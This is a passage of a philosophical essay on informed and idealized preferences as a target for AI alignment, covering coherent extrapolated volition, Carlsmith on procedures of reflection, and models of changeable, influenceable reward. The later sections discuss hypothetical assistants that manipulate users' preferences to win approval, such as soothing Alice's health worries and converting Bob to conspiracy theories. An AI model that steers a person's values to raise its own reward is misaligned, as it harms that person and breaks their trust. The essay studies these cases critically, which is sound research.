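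Heathwood's answer about manipulation is deliberately anti-paternalistic. His example is a man who watches late-night infomercials and ends up wanting a vacuum device that cuts hair. Very often buying it does him no good overall, because he no longer wants it by the time it arrives or he needed the money for other things. But if he is pleased with it when it arrives, Heathwood thinks it is good for him, however the advertisers got him to want it. Some would object that the desire isn't authentic. Heathwood thinks this can only mean that it conflicts with many of the man's other desires, and those are already counted in working out what does him good overall.

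Actualism handles harmful desires no better than idealization does. Heathwood accepts that success is good for a terrorist who wants above all to see children suffer, and adds that such a man outrages people partly because he is doing so well. Similarly, he thinks that the man who counts blades of grass may have high well-being but lacks excellence, which people also care about. Actualism also doesn't answer the objection that preferences rest on reasons. If anything, it makes the problem worse, because an informed preference at least responds to what the thing is really like. Heathwood suspects that the simple theory is false, but his reason is the case of the stranger on the train rather than any of these desires.

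Disowned desires are harder for a theory of actual preferences to handle. If each daily injection of Parfit's drug adds 10 units of welfare, a year of them adds 3,650, and it is hard to see what in an ordinary life could match that. Heathwood's later theory counts only what genuinely attracts people, so it would exclude a craving that drives the addict to the needle without making the injection appealing. But Enoch can then ask why attraction matters, just as he asked Hubin. The theory would also have to count the injections if a drug made them attractive.

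Adapted preferences are the hardest case for actualists. Suppose that over her life the obedient wife has desires worth 18 satisfied and desires worth 2 frustrated, for a total of 16. That total alone gives actualists no grounds for objecting to her obedience, but they can compare it with the total for the life she would have had if she had stayed at school and kept her wages. In that life she would have wanted more things and wanted them more strongly. Suppose desires worth 45 would have been satisfied and desires worth 15 frustrated, for a total of 30. Learning to obey has then left her 14 worse off.

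Heathwood uses such a comparison to explain how a twin who likes Mozart could be better off than one who likes Muzak. The Muzak lover is more likely to get bored, and his desires may never be as strong. Lemaire also counts only actual attitudes, but he allows people to criticize those attitudes from within their own outlook. He wants a theory that can guide people without being implicitly paternalistic, and argues that even actualist theories that idealize only lightly are sometimes too paternalistic.

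The wife's result depends on the figures, however. Suppose that employers and relatives obstruct educated women so much that she would have satisfied desires worth 45 but frustrated desires worth 35. Her total would be 10, and learning to obey would have made her better off by 6. Heathwood accepts this kind of result about music, since someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets is probably better off with a taste for Muzak. It is much harder to accept that a girl benefits from learning to obey because everyone around her would punish her for doing anything else. An actualist can still condemn the obstruction, because without it she could have had 30, but has to recommend the training as long as the obstruction continues.

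Actualists face a further problem even when the figures favour school. The wife doesn't now have the ambitions that school would give her. The theory implies that she would gain by acquiring and fulfilling them, but it also implies that she would gain by acquiring and satisfying a craving for Parfit's drug. Counting preferences about whole lives would rule out the drug, but the wife's preference about her whole life is to obey her husband. To recommend school and not the drug, an actualist has to explain why ambitions are worth acquiring and cravings aren't. Her current preferences don't explain the difference, because she would turn down both.

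## Who chooses the procedure of reflection

Preferentists who idealize face a more general version of the actualists' problem with school and Parfit's drug. Years of reflection change people, and different ways of reflecting can change the same person in different directions. A preferentist who appeals to what people would want on reflection has to specify a way of reflecting and explain why that one counts.

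### What coherent extrapolated volition does to a person

Coherent extrapolated volition is the most ambitious attempt to use idealized preferences to guide AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would then act on the wishes that enough of them strongly shared. Most of the difficulties arise before the AI looks for shared wishes, when it extrapolates what a single person would wish.

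The simplest operation is knowing more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred has decided on box A but his volition is for box B, so giving him box A wouldn't really help him. As with the job in Los Angeles, only a belief needs correcting. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how Fred would want someone to program one. Fred would need years of education to answer. Yudkowsky thinks different possible Freds would probably write different AIs, and wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

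Thinking faster seems harmless when it only improves the means to an end. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also includes thinking more intelligently under "faster", even with extra neurons. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, instead describes considering more arguments and assessing their validity. When the arguments are about what is worth wanting, assessing them presupposes a standard for telling good ones from bad ones.

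The third operation makes Fred more the person he wished he were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect people. The AI examines Fred's mind and learns that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

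This presupposes, as theories of endorsement do, that Fred's wish to be free of hatred has authority over the hatred. The result also depends on what Fred happens to wish. If a gangster is ashamed of his soft heart and wants to be more ruthless, the same operation would grant his wish. Yudkowsky suspects that every culture contains people who long to be better, but he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless.

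Yudkowsky wants people to have a say in the procedure too. The AI would count one of Fred's desires only if Fred would want it counted, and it could eventually replace the whole procedure with one that people preferred. But the AI needs a procedure to find out what they would prefer, so the programmers have to write the first one. Yudkowsky admits that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own criterion. He accepts this as long as the result is a nice place to live, but the procedure was supposed to determine what counts as nice.

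He also considers a safeguard, a broad-minded person called the Last Judge who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI and are horrified that the future it plans contains no glorious deaths in battle. A Greek Last Judge would presumably have said no. The veto protects people against a disastrous error in the procedure, but it also lets them reject an improvement because it conflicts with their present values.

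Yudkowsky says extrapolated wishes would have no moral authority, so he needn't claim that they make anything good. He offers the proposal as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own values on everyone else. But Arbital pairs it with a theory on which to ask what is right is to ask what an idealized version of oneself would want. On that theory, arbitrary rules are a bigger problem, as they were for the parliament of possible selves.

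### The novel and the bliss machine

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined theories of this stronger kind in 2021. He pointed out that brainwashing or a blow to the head could turn almost anyone into a person who wants to eat bricks, and nobody would call that idealization. Enoch's objection about accuracy applies to the natural explanation, which is that such treatment makes people worse at judging what is good.

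Two of Carlsmith's cases are harder than brainwashing. In one, an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. Does ideal reflection include reading it? In the other, a machine produces such intense bliss that people who spend time in it come to think nothing else is as good. They may have discovered how good bliss is, or they may have become addicted. The converts are sure they have learned something, but the altruist, who isn't converted yet, has to decide whether to believe them.

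Carlsmith considers three possible answers. One procedure might be right whatever the person thinks of it, the person's actual attitudes might determine which procedure is right, or their idealized attitudes might.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks. Someone who knows everything has no reason to wait for more facts, so full information seems a natural place to stop. But knowing everything about the novel could mean having read it, or only knowing what it says and how it affects readers. The altruist already has an accurate forecast of how it would affect her, but that doesn't settle whether she should trust the egoist she would become. The machine is also a problem for Sobel's defence of information, because it changes people by giving them an accurate impression of what bliss is like.

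Learning would be easier to separate from corruption if people's ultimate aims stayed fixed while they learned. Carlsmith imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written into one part of its code. Engineers could add to its knowledge and check that the goal hadn't changed. They also wouldn't need to idealize the robot to find out what it valued, since they could read the code. In human beings, habits, beliefs and desires all influence one another, and no separate part contains the ultimate aims.

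### Reading two books in a different order

Because information affects this tangle, the order in which it arrives can matter. A simplified model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how. Let $w$ be the weight that a person gives to some value V, such as loyalty to family when it conflicts with fairness to strangers. The weight runs from 0 to 1, and the person sides with V when it is above 0.5. Book A moves the weight halfway to 1, and book B halves it:

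$$A: w \to \frac{1+w}{2} \qquad\qquad B: w \to \frac{w}{2}$$

| Order | Start | After one book | After both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Against V |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | For V |

The person has read the same two books in both cases, so a requirement of full information doesn't favour either verdict.

Rereading the books doesn't remove the effect of their order. The weight at the end of each round approaches one third if the person keeps reading A and then B, and two thirds if he keeps reading B and then A. Each round also removes three quarters of the starting weight's remaining influence. A devoted son who starts at 0.9 and a stern judge who starts at 0.1 therefore approach the same weight if they read the books in the same order. The books and their order produce this agreement, and neither man has discovered anything about what he cared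 about at the start.

One could object that no rational person would respond to the books this way. Suppose instead that A triples the odds in favour of V and B divides them by three. Starting from 0.5, each book alone has the same effect as before, but reading both returns the person to 0.5 in either order. Ideal reasoners reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in, since whether a detective finds the glove or the letter first doesn't affect whether the suspect is guilty. That is a good reason when there is a fact for the evidence to bear on. A preferentist could still impose the rule on reflection about values, as a norm of consistency, but the person would then be as undecided after reading both books as before.

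Even someone with all the facts has conflicts to settle, so a fuller procedure must include a way to settle them. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Carlsmith asks how much weight this process should give to simple principles when they clash with firm intuitions. Physicists can check whether simple theories tend to predict well, but preferentists have no independent truth about values against which to check simple principles. Requiring the procedure to be free from bias raises the same problem, since it's unclear what counts as a bias in someone's values if there are no correct values for it to distort.

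### Letting people choose how to reflect

Perhaps people should choose their own procedure of reflection. If the altruist doesn't want to become an egoist, then her ideal reflection doesn't include the novel, and nobody else has to decide whether it is brainwashing. This fits the spirit of preferentism, and Yudkowsky's third operation already relies on a similar idea.

But the obedient wife might likewise refuse to read *A Doll's House*, in which a wife walks out on her husband, because she fears the play would change what she wants. If a person's actual attitudes select the procedure, her refusal is as justified as the altruist's. Carlsmith worries more generally that this approach makes people infallible about how they should reflect. Some would choose to settle their convictions early and never hear the evidence against them, as Maud the ascetic might. Idealization was supposed to explain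 how people can be wrong about what is good for them, but they also seem able to be wrong about how they should reflect.

People may also have no settled view about how to reflect. Someone may trust careful argument at some times and gut feeling at others, and asking them to resolve this in the best way only raises the question of which way is best. Carlsmith adds that even a settled view about reflection is just one of a person's attitudes. Suppose a woman endorses a method and then finds that it would make her give up her loyalty to her friends. She could give up the loyalty, or she could equally well conclude that the method is flawed.

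### Procedures that approve of themselves

The natural reply to Maud is that she wouldn't choose her procedure if she were better informed. But this reply is circular, because it appeals to her idealized attitudes and so already needs a procedure for idealizing them. A preferentist could avoid the circularity by requiring only that anyone who went through a procedure would endorse having done so.

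Too many procedures pass this test. The altruist who reads the novel becomes an egoist, and as an egoist she is glad to have read it. The man in the bliss machine is also glad to be there. Carlsmith observes that someone who brainwashed him into loving paperclips could probably also make him believe that the brainwashing had shown him the truth.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) relies on later approval for one of its constraints on AI systems that interact with people over time. The constraint concerns a person's dissatisfaction, at a chosen final date, with the path that led there. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would then prefer some readily available change to the path, and low if the person stably endorses it. This would catch an assistant whose advice people come to regret, but not one that talked someone into the bliss machine, because that person would have no regrets by the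 final date. The choice of date also matters, since people can regret something for ten years and then be grateful for it.

A stricter theory could demand more checking. It might rely on what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, as long as another ten copies would approve every step of the reasoning. Carlsmith finds this appealing but can't see why it should be ten copies rather than a hundred, or why anyone should stop after a thousand years. A longer process might always reveal a mistake that a shorter one had missed. If the outcome is what makes something good, the process has to end somewhere, and he finds it hard to accept any particular stopping point.

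### Small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Carlsmith that nobody has to choose the final procedure now. People are in a bad position to think about what is good while they are fending off catastrophe or fighting each other. They could begin by imagining a version of themselves without those pressures, whom they'd trust more than themselves, and let that version choose the next improvement. The process would continue in small steps, with each version approving the next.

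Christiano grants that even the simplest of these steps involves a value judgment, because a person has conflicting desires and an early change can shift the balance between them, determining which prevail later. He also expects the method to become less useful once the most obvious problems are solved. He agrees with Carlsmith that idealized judgment doesn't work as a definition of goodness, and recommends it only as a heuristic. That seems sensible, since most people would rather make an important decision after a night's sleep than in the middle of a quarrel.

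A series of small changes can still leave a person with values that would have appalled them at the start, even if they approve of each change as it comes. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) raised an objection of this kind to extrapolating volition step by step. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives an example in which Gandhi can earn a million dollars for every pill he takes, but each pill makes him slightly more willing to kill. He plans to stop after five, when he will still be 95 per cent himself. The 95-per-cent Gandhi then sees nothing wrong with taking five more, and so on, until he is rampaging through Delhi.

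The suggested remedy is for the original Gandhi to set a limit in advance. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. This protects him from his later selves, but the obedient wife could protect her present outlook just as well by making the same arrangement about reading books.

A reader in the discussion of *Mahatma Armstrong* proposed a different test, in which the first self argues with the last and the last self's values count only if the first is eventually convinced. The extrapolation goes only as far as later selves can persuade the first, so it might reach the fourth self in the series but not the seventh. Gandhi would keep his pacifism under this test, and the wife might learn something from a later self who had kept her wages.

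The test depends on what counts as being convinced. A much cleverer later self might convince the earlier one through rhetoric. Carlsmith considers discounting any persuasion that would have worked equally well for a different conclusion, which would exclude an orator who can talk people into anything. But this rule wouldn't exclude the novel, which makes people egoists because of what it says. And it might exclude a man's love of his home town, since he would have loved another town if he had grown up there.

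### Accepting that some questions stay open

A preferentist could accept that different procedures disagree about some things, and rely on the procedures where they agree. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him however the idealization is specified. Arbital's proposal for AI is similar. If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes oppose turning people into paperclips but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings.

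Yudkowsky thinks a warning from someone's distant future self should carry more weight than a recommendation. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our descendants will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That's probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, though it may not be a good reason to fill our lives with them. When predictions about people's wishes become too uncertain, an early version of his AI would consult a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

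These are reasonable policies for a machine that might be wrong. But a theory of the good that adopted them would imply little about people like the altruist, because the procedures that include the novel give different answers from those that don't. A critic might also ask how Carlsmith knows which versions of himself are plausible. He has good grounds for excluding those who became brick-eaters after a blow to the head, but those grounds include a view about what reflection ought to be like.

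One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that the altruist has something to lose by deferring to a procedure of reflection. She already cares about other people, and she could lose that concern by deferring to a procedure she had no special reason to follow. According to this reader, only someone whose values are still unformed has nothing to lose. If all the procedures agree, that person learns what she would want on reflection, and if they don't, no result is more correct than another.

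### Deciding without a final authority

Carlsmith concludes that no idealized self has final authority. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that would produce it. What the friend would want under certain conditions is just another fact, and he has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith still finds it helpful to imagine what wiser versions of himself would say, but he treats them as advisors and trusts them less as they become harder to understand.

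This avoids a circularity. Suppose a woman believes that what is good is whatever she would judge good with full information, and she then acquires full information. To find out whether pleasure is good, she has to find out what she would judge, and she can do that only by judging, so at some point she has to make up her mind. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 2004. He didn't want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning, in case they stopped inventing their own philosophies and could only consult their volitions.

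Carlsmith admits that he can't fully explain how such a decision differs from an arbitrary one. His view also offers a preferentist less than the theories he criticizes. On his view, people can still be wrong about how to get what they value, as the professor can be about the air in Los Angeles, but beyond that they can choose how far to trust various imagined versions of themselves. Carlsmith's account doesn't imply that the obedient wife is mistaken if she considers the opinions of all her imagined selves, including the one who left her husband, and decides that she prefers her own.

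### Fixed requirements and open destinations

Some recent work on AI tries to keep an improved target without relying on a single procedure to find it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of deciding what the target should be from the problems of finding out what people want and dealing with changes in the target. In those terms, the choice of procedure belongs to the first problem, and better predictions won't solve it. With a perfect predictor of the reader in the model, the designer would know that one order gives 0.375 and the other 0.625, but would still have to choose an order.

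Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want to fix some requirements in advance. Their AI aims at competence, which means solving people's problems, and it must be accurate, honest and lawful. They complain that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down", because the only test of a correct answer is what people would want. If idealized humanity approved of well-meant lies, an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would tell them, but Kazeev and Phan's proposal would forbid such lies however much good they would do.

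Kazeev and Phan defend their requirements by arguing that knowing more and thinking faster already presuppose accuracy and competence, and that almost any set of goals is easier to achieve where people are honest and rules are predictable. They also say that the requirements reflect what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would want to encounter. These defences support the requirements only when the requirements are useful or wanted. A person who would benefit from a comforting lie, and would approve of it on reflection, is an exception to both. Kazeev and Phan do not allow the exception, so in that case honesty overrides preferences. Yudkowsky foresaw the temptation to write in fixed rules and resisted it, because he thought that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

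Critics may say that the requirements are just Western values. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence comes from some tradition, but they reply that each requirement has an external benchmark. Accuracy, for example, is measured against reality, and honesty against what the speaker believes. Such a benchmark lets us check whether an AI is honest, but it doesn't show why honesty should come first, since we can also check whether a wife obeys her husband. Beyond the minimum requirements, they allow AI to adapt to people's values wherever no benchmark makes one side correct and neither side violates the requirements. They say that gender roles have no such benchmark. By that criterion, an honest and lawful assistant could apparently help the wife hand over her wages, even though Kazeev and Phan object to AI that reproduces a population's misogyny.

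In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing, but unlike Yudkowsky, they don't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. They draw on theories that emphasize pleasure, desire, objective goods and virtue without choosing among them, and they leave individuals and communities to decide which goals a system should pursue. They contrast consented guidance, in which people authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, with technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets the goals. A person could also choose a system that just follows instructions.

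This makes the order of the books less of a problem, since two readers can end up in different places without either having gone wrong. It also gives people's present attitudes authority over how they will change. Consented guidance is attractive in cases like that of a man who authorizes a system to help him drink less. But the obedient wife could authorize one to help her stop wanting to keep her wages. She already reproaches herself for that desire, so the system would serve a higher-order goal of her own.

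## Informed preferences as a target for AI when values change

An assistant that helps people change in the ways they have authorized also affects what they will authorize next. This would do little harm if preferences changed only because people learned things, since the assistant could aim at what people would want after learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, but they call informed preferences a partial solution for AI because preferences also change without people becoming better informed.

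### Learning, drifting and choosing to change

People may discover preferences they had all along, as when someone moves to the country and finds that she can't stand the quiet. They may change their minds because a belief was wrong, as the professor would about Los Angeles. Or they may think harder about what matters to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that in each case an AI system could aim at the preferences the person would end up with. They suggest predicting the results of harder thinking by modelling people as reasoners with limited time and ability, and adding formal rules for reasoning about values. Someone has to choose those rules, so this part of the solution still has the problem of choosing a procedure of reflection.

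Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that informed preferences resolve cases of what they call genuine value change. A person may gradually lose interest in politics, take up an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life. A person's preferences may also adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences in all these cases, they say, are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones.

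That claim seems too strong for the art form case. Someone who has played the cello for five years has learned things about cello music, but she has also come to care about it, and it is hard to say how much of that is due to what she learned. The claim is safer for drift and adaptation, where there may be nothing new to know.

If we can't use information to rank a person's earlier and later preferences, an AI designer has few good options. A system that serves whatever the person currently wants may shift those wants in undesirable directions. Serving only the preferences that arose legitimately requires a way to tell which changes are legitimate. Adding up preferences from different times requires weights, and the woman choosing between a career, a family and a convent had no neutral way to set them.

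### Alice and her assistant

A theory of a person's good can allow for the possibility that she might become any of several different people, each of whom would approve of her own life, without influencing which one she becomes. An AI assistant that she talks to every day might influence this. If its success is measured by her later approval, it can succeed by changing her so that she approves.

Micah Carroll and colleagues give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Suppose its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. It therefore reassures her and supports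 her fast-food diet. In the end Alice is truly satisfied and endorses the assistant's influence, though it would have horrified her at the start.

An accurate account of her health might bring the worries back. But suppose the assistant never misleads her, and she ends up knowing the risks and minding them less, as many people do. Her earlier and later selves then have the same information but disagree about what to do with it.

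### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. If $\theta$ is a state of mind, then $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score that the person in that state gives to the system's taking action $a$ and moving the world from $s$ to $s'$. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should do:

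| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system may gain by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence that wins final approval counts as success |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early preferences can become locked in, or the later person may be miserable |
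| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that development, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the development of preferences unchanged | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait does well |
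| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone must choose the version, and serving it can push the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than with no system | Inaction may be the only option left |

A second example shows how the real-time and final definitions reward influence. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him some. Seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score further conspiracy theories at 100 and their absence at −100. Over $H$ steps, leaving him alone earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one:

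$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

This is more than $10H$ when the system looks three or more steps ahead, so a system that maximizes real-time reward will then convert him. Under the final definition, the system will convert him even if it looks only one step ahead, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. Under the initial definition, the system protects Bob as he is now. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to change his mind.

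Informed preferences belong under privileged reward, where Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition and attempts to correct for cognitive biases. They see nothing wrong with privileging a version of someone that leads to good behaviour. But the designer must already know what good behaviour is to pick that version, and the version was supposed to determine it. Even a well-chosen version may not be enough. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he knows that being one would make him unhappy and that he would hate it. If the designer privileges this Derek, the system will encourage him to become a poet, and the person he becomes will wish it hadn't.

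Unambiguous desirability resembles the rule that one life is better than another only if all of a person's informed selves prefer it, and has the same drawback. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because Bob's current self objects to every other option.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, but she doesn't want it to. Once energized, she would want it to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's, but many people will side with Bob's earlier preferences and Diana's later ones. No rule based only on the numbers can give both verdicts.

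Requiring preferences to be informed separates Bob from Diana, since conspiracy theorists usually have false beliefs and people who have just exercised needn't. Other pairs are harder to separate this way. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran mention recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. The fan may know everything about the band, so whether the fan is more like Bob or Diana depends on what we think of spending one's life that way. Better measurement wouldn't settle this, because the question remains even if, as Carroll and colleagues assume, the designer knows the reward function of every version of the person and how the system's actions would change it.

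### Steering Alice towards approval

Kanwal and Tran want a system to improve a person's well-being, which it must estimate, while keeping within several constraints. Their limit on a person's dissatisfaction at the final date can be written as

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $D_{\text{refl}}$ is the dissatisfaction, $\tau$ is the whole course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the final time $T$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

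We can assign invented numbers to a year of Alice's life. If the assistant leaves her worries alone, she ends the year ambivalent, and her endorsement of what happened is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it steers her by soothing her worries, her endorsement is 0.9. We define dissatisfaction as one minus endorsement.

| | Endorsement at $T$ | Dissatisfaction at $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.6 | 0.4 |
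| Steered | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Taken alone, the test favours steering. If the designers tolerate dissatisfaction of up to 0.2, steering Alice passes and leaving her alone fails. If they tolerate 0.5, both pass and the choice depends on the estimate of her well-being. Kanwal and Tran include both satisfaction and objective flourishing in well-being, so Alice's health could count against steering her. But that objection would come from a view about what is good for her regardless of what she prefers.

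Their other constraints rule out steering in some versions of the case but not in others. Inner coherence requires that a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values not persistently conflict. Steering helps Alice satisfy this constraint, because she stops feeling guilty about burgers. Epistemic integrity forbids the system from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that shape her preferences. It would stop the assistant from telling her that fast food is harmless, but not from dwelling on comforting truths or changing the subject whenever she mentions her heart.

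Bounded influence is the constraint that bears most directly on steering. It compares Alice's preferences under the assistant's policy with those she would have under some baseline policy, and limits the difference. Suppose her concern for her health would stay at 0.8 on the baseline, and steering lowers it by 0.05 a month until it reaches 0.2 after a year. The gap is 0.05 after one month and 0.6 after twelve, and the monthly gaps add up to

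$$0.05 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 12) = 3.9$$

A total budget below 3.9 therefore rules out steering her, as does a limit below 0.6 on the gap at any one time. But distance measures the size of a change and not its direction, so an assistant that raised a careless man's concern for his health from 0.2 to 0.8 at the same pace would use up exactly the same budget. The designers could allow the coaching and forbid the soothing only by changing the baseline in one of the cases or deciding that one kind of change is better.

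Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this. They suggest minimal intervention as a baseline in some settings and a human tutor as the baseline in education. They say no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. The baseline is the problem for the obedient wife, because a tight limit on influence would preserve what her parents taught her.

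Their remaining constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires a system to preserve a person's options when it is unsure what she wants, including her ability to develop different beliefs and preferences. This would protect Alice while she was undecided, but less so once the assistant had made her preferences clear and stable. The designers would therefore have to apply the constraint to the steering itself, while she still had doubts.

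### Whose rule forbids the steering?

Kanwal and Tran call their constraints meta-preferences, but the designers impose them regardless of what Alice prefers. Kanwal and Tran describe them as normative choices and don't claim that they are uniquely correct. Limiting the assistant's influence still differs from requiring Alice to value her health, because the limit restricts what the assistant may do to her and leaves her free to eat as she likes. A preferentist about well-being can accept the limit without conceding anything about what is good for Alice. Someone who thinks that an AI should simply satisfy preferences can't accept it, because it applies even when breaking it would leave Alice more satisfied.

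Alice might supply the rule herself by telling the assistant in January not to try to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions evaluate changes to those same functions, so that a wish like Alice's could count explicitly. This is probably the preferentist's best answer, since it forbids the steering on the grounds that Alice objected to it. But in December Alice is glad that the assistant ignored her. Her January preference takes priority only if people's wishes before an influence count for more than their wishes afterwards. That principle is attractive in Alice's case, but it would equally support the obedient wife's refusal to read *A Doll's House*.

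In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Freezing people's values is therefore not a safe default. If Alice thought over her January diet and changed her mind, an assistant that held her to it would be preventing a legitimate change. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* develops the argument, and Ammann tentatively connects legitimacy with self-determination, though she recognizes that this leaves much unsettled.

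Self-determination rules out soothing that Alice doesn't notice. Its implications for her original instruction are less clear, because she decided in January that the assistant should refuse her requests and later decided that it shouldn't. Like Christman's test of how a desire developed, self-determination concerns how her values form and leaves their content open. It is still a normative standard, and it would apply even to a person who doesn't care whether she determined her own values, as long as she likes them.

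### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences shouldn't be the target at all. A system that serves one person should instead follow norms suited to its role, so a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. They think training already works more like this than its usual description suggests, because the people who compare a model's outputs mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would like as users.

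On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone prefers or that a preference in one setting holds in another. If two options seem incomparable, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending that one is better. It respects the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so if someone wants to hurt a rival in anger, it might dissuade them and might refuse to help.

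These norms forbid the assistant to manipulate Alice, even if she would be pleased afterwards. This is an advantage over judging the assistant by her final preferences, because it can't meet the norms better just by changing her. The norms are less helpful when she asks for the burger. Her health is presumably among the values that can override a request, but the assistant must also let her values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, which can include drift. So the assistant needs an account of which changes are acceptable, just as a designer who started from her preferences would.

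Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by AI systems to negotiate the norms for those systems. They doubt that anyone can put ideal observers or coherent extrapolated volition into practice, yet they sometimes appeal to reflection themselves. For example, they suggest that copyright holders might have a veto even if most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. One justification they offer is that everyone would "reflectively prefer" such a policy once they properly understood its costs and benefits. That is an informed preference, though they use it to justify a rule rather than to determine what is good for an individual. They don't depend on it, because they also offer a justification from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which requires principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

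Zhi-Xuan and colleagues depend more on idealization when people haven't agreed. They propose aligning systems with norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or standards that "we would collectively endorse". To work out what people would agree to, we have to specify how much they know, how well they reason and how much bargaining power each has. These are conditions like C in the original schema, now applied to everyone who has a say in the rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards thick idealization, a demanding version in which the parties recognize one another as reasonable and can justify the rules to each other.

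Actual negotiation avoids relying on hypothetical preferences, but it relies on the attitudes people already have. The obedient wife's neighbours might all agree, as she does, that a good household assistant defers to the husband. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could object that the agreement wasn't fair, or that someone could reasonably reject it, and I think they would be right. They would be appealing to a standard of fairness or reasonableness, and the people who made the agreement don't think it fails that standard.

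So they have moved idealization from the user to the people who set the rules. This is still an improvement for an AI system. The assistant no longer has to predict what an idealized Alice would prefer, and neighbours can read, dispute and revise a public rule, which they can't do with a prediction about her. But assistants that talk to most of a population could still gradually change what it thinks a good assistant is, and Carroll and colleagues say their model should extend to the changing preferences of a whole society.

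In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026), another recent critic, similarly counts human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final standard, and offers reflective equilibrium as one model for evaluating them.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, likewise argue that correcting preferences for ignorance, bias or addiction relies on norms from outside those preferences. They propose thick models of value, which represent what people value, why they value it, and how it connects to other values. The models constrain the form of a value without dictating its content, as a grammar does for sentences. One version counts a criterion as a value only if people treat it as part of living well rather than as a means to something else, which would usually exclude "acquiring wealth". Such a model could help an assistant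 learn that a user asking about healthy living cares about vitality and joy in exercise rather than the best possible test results.
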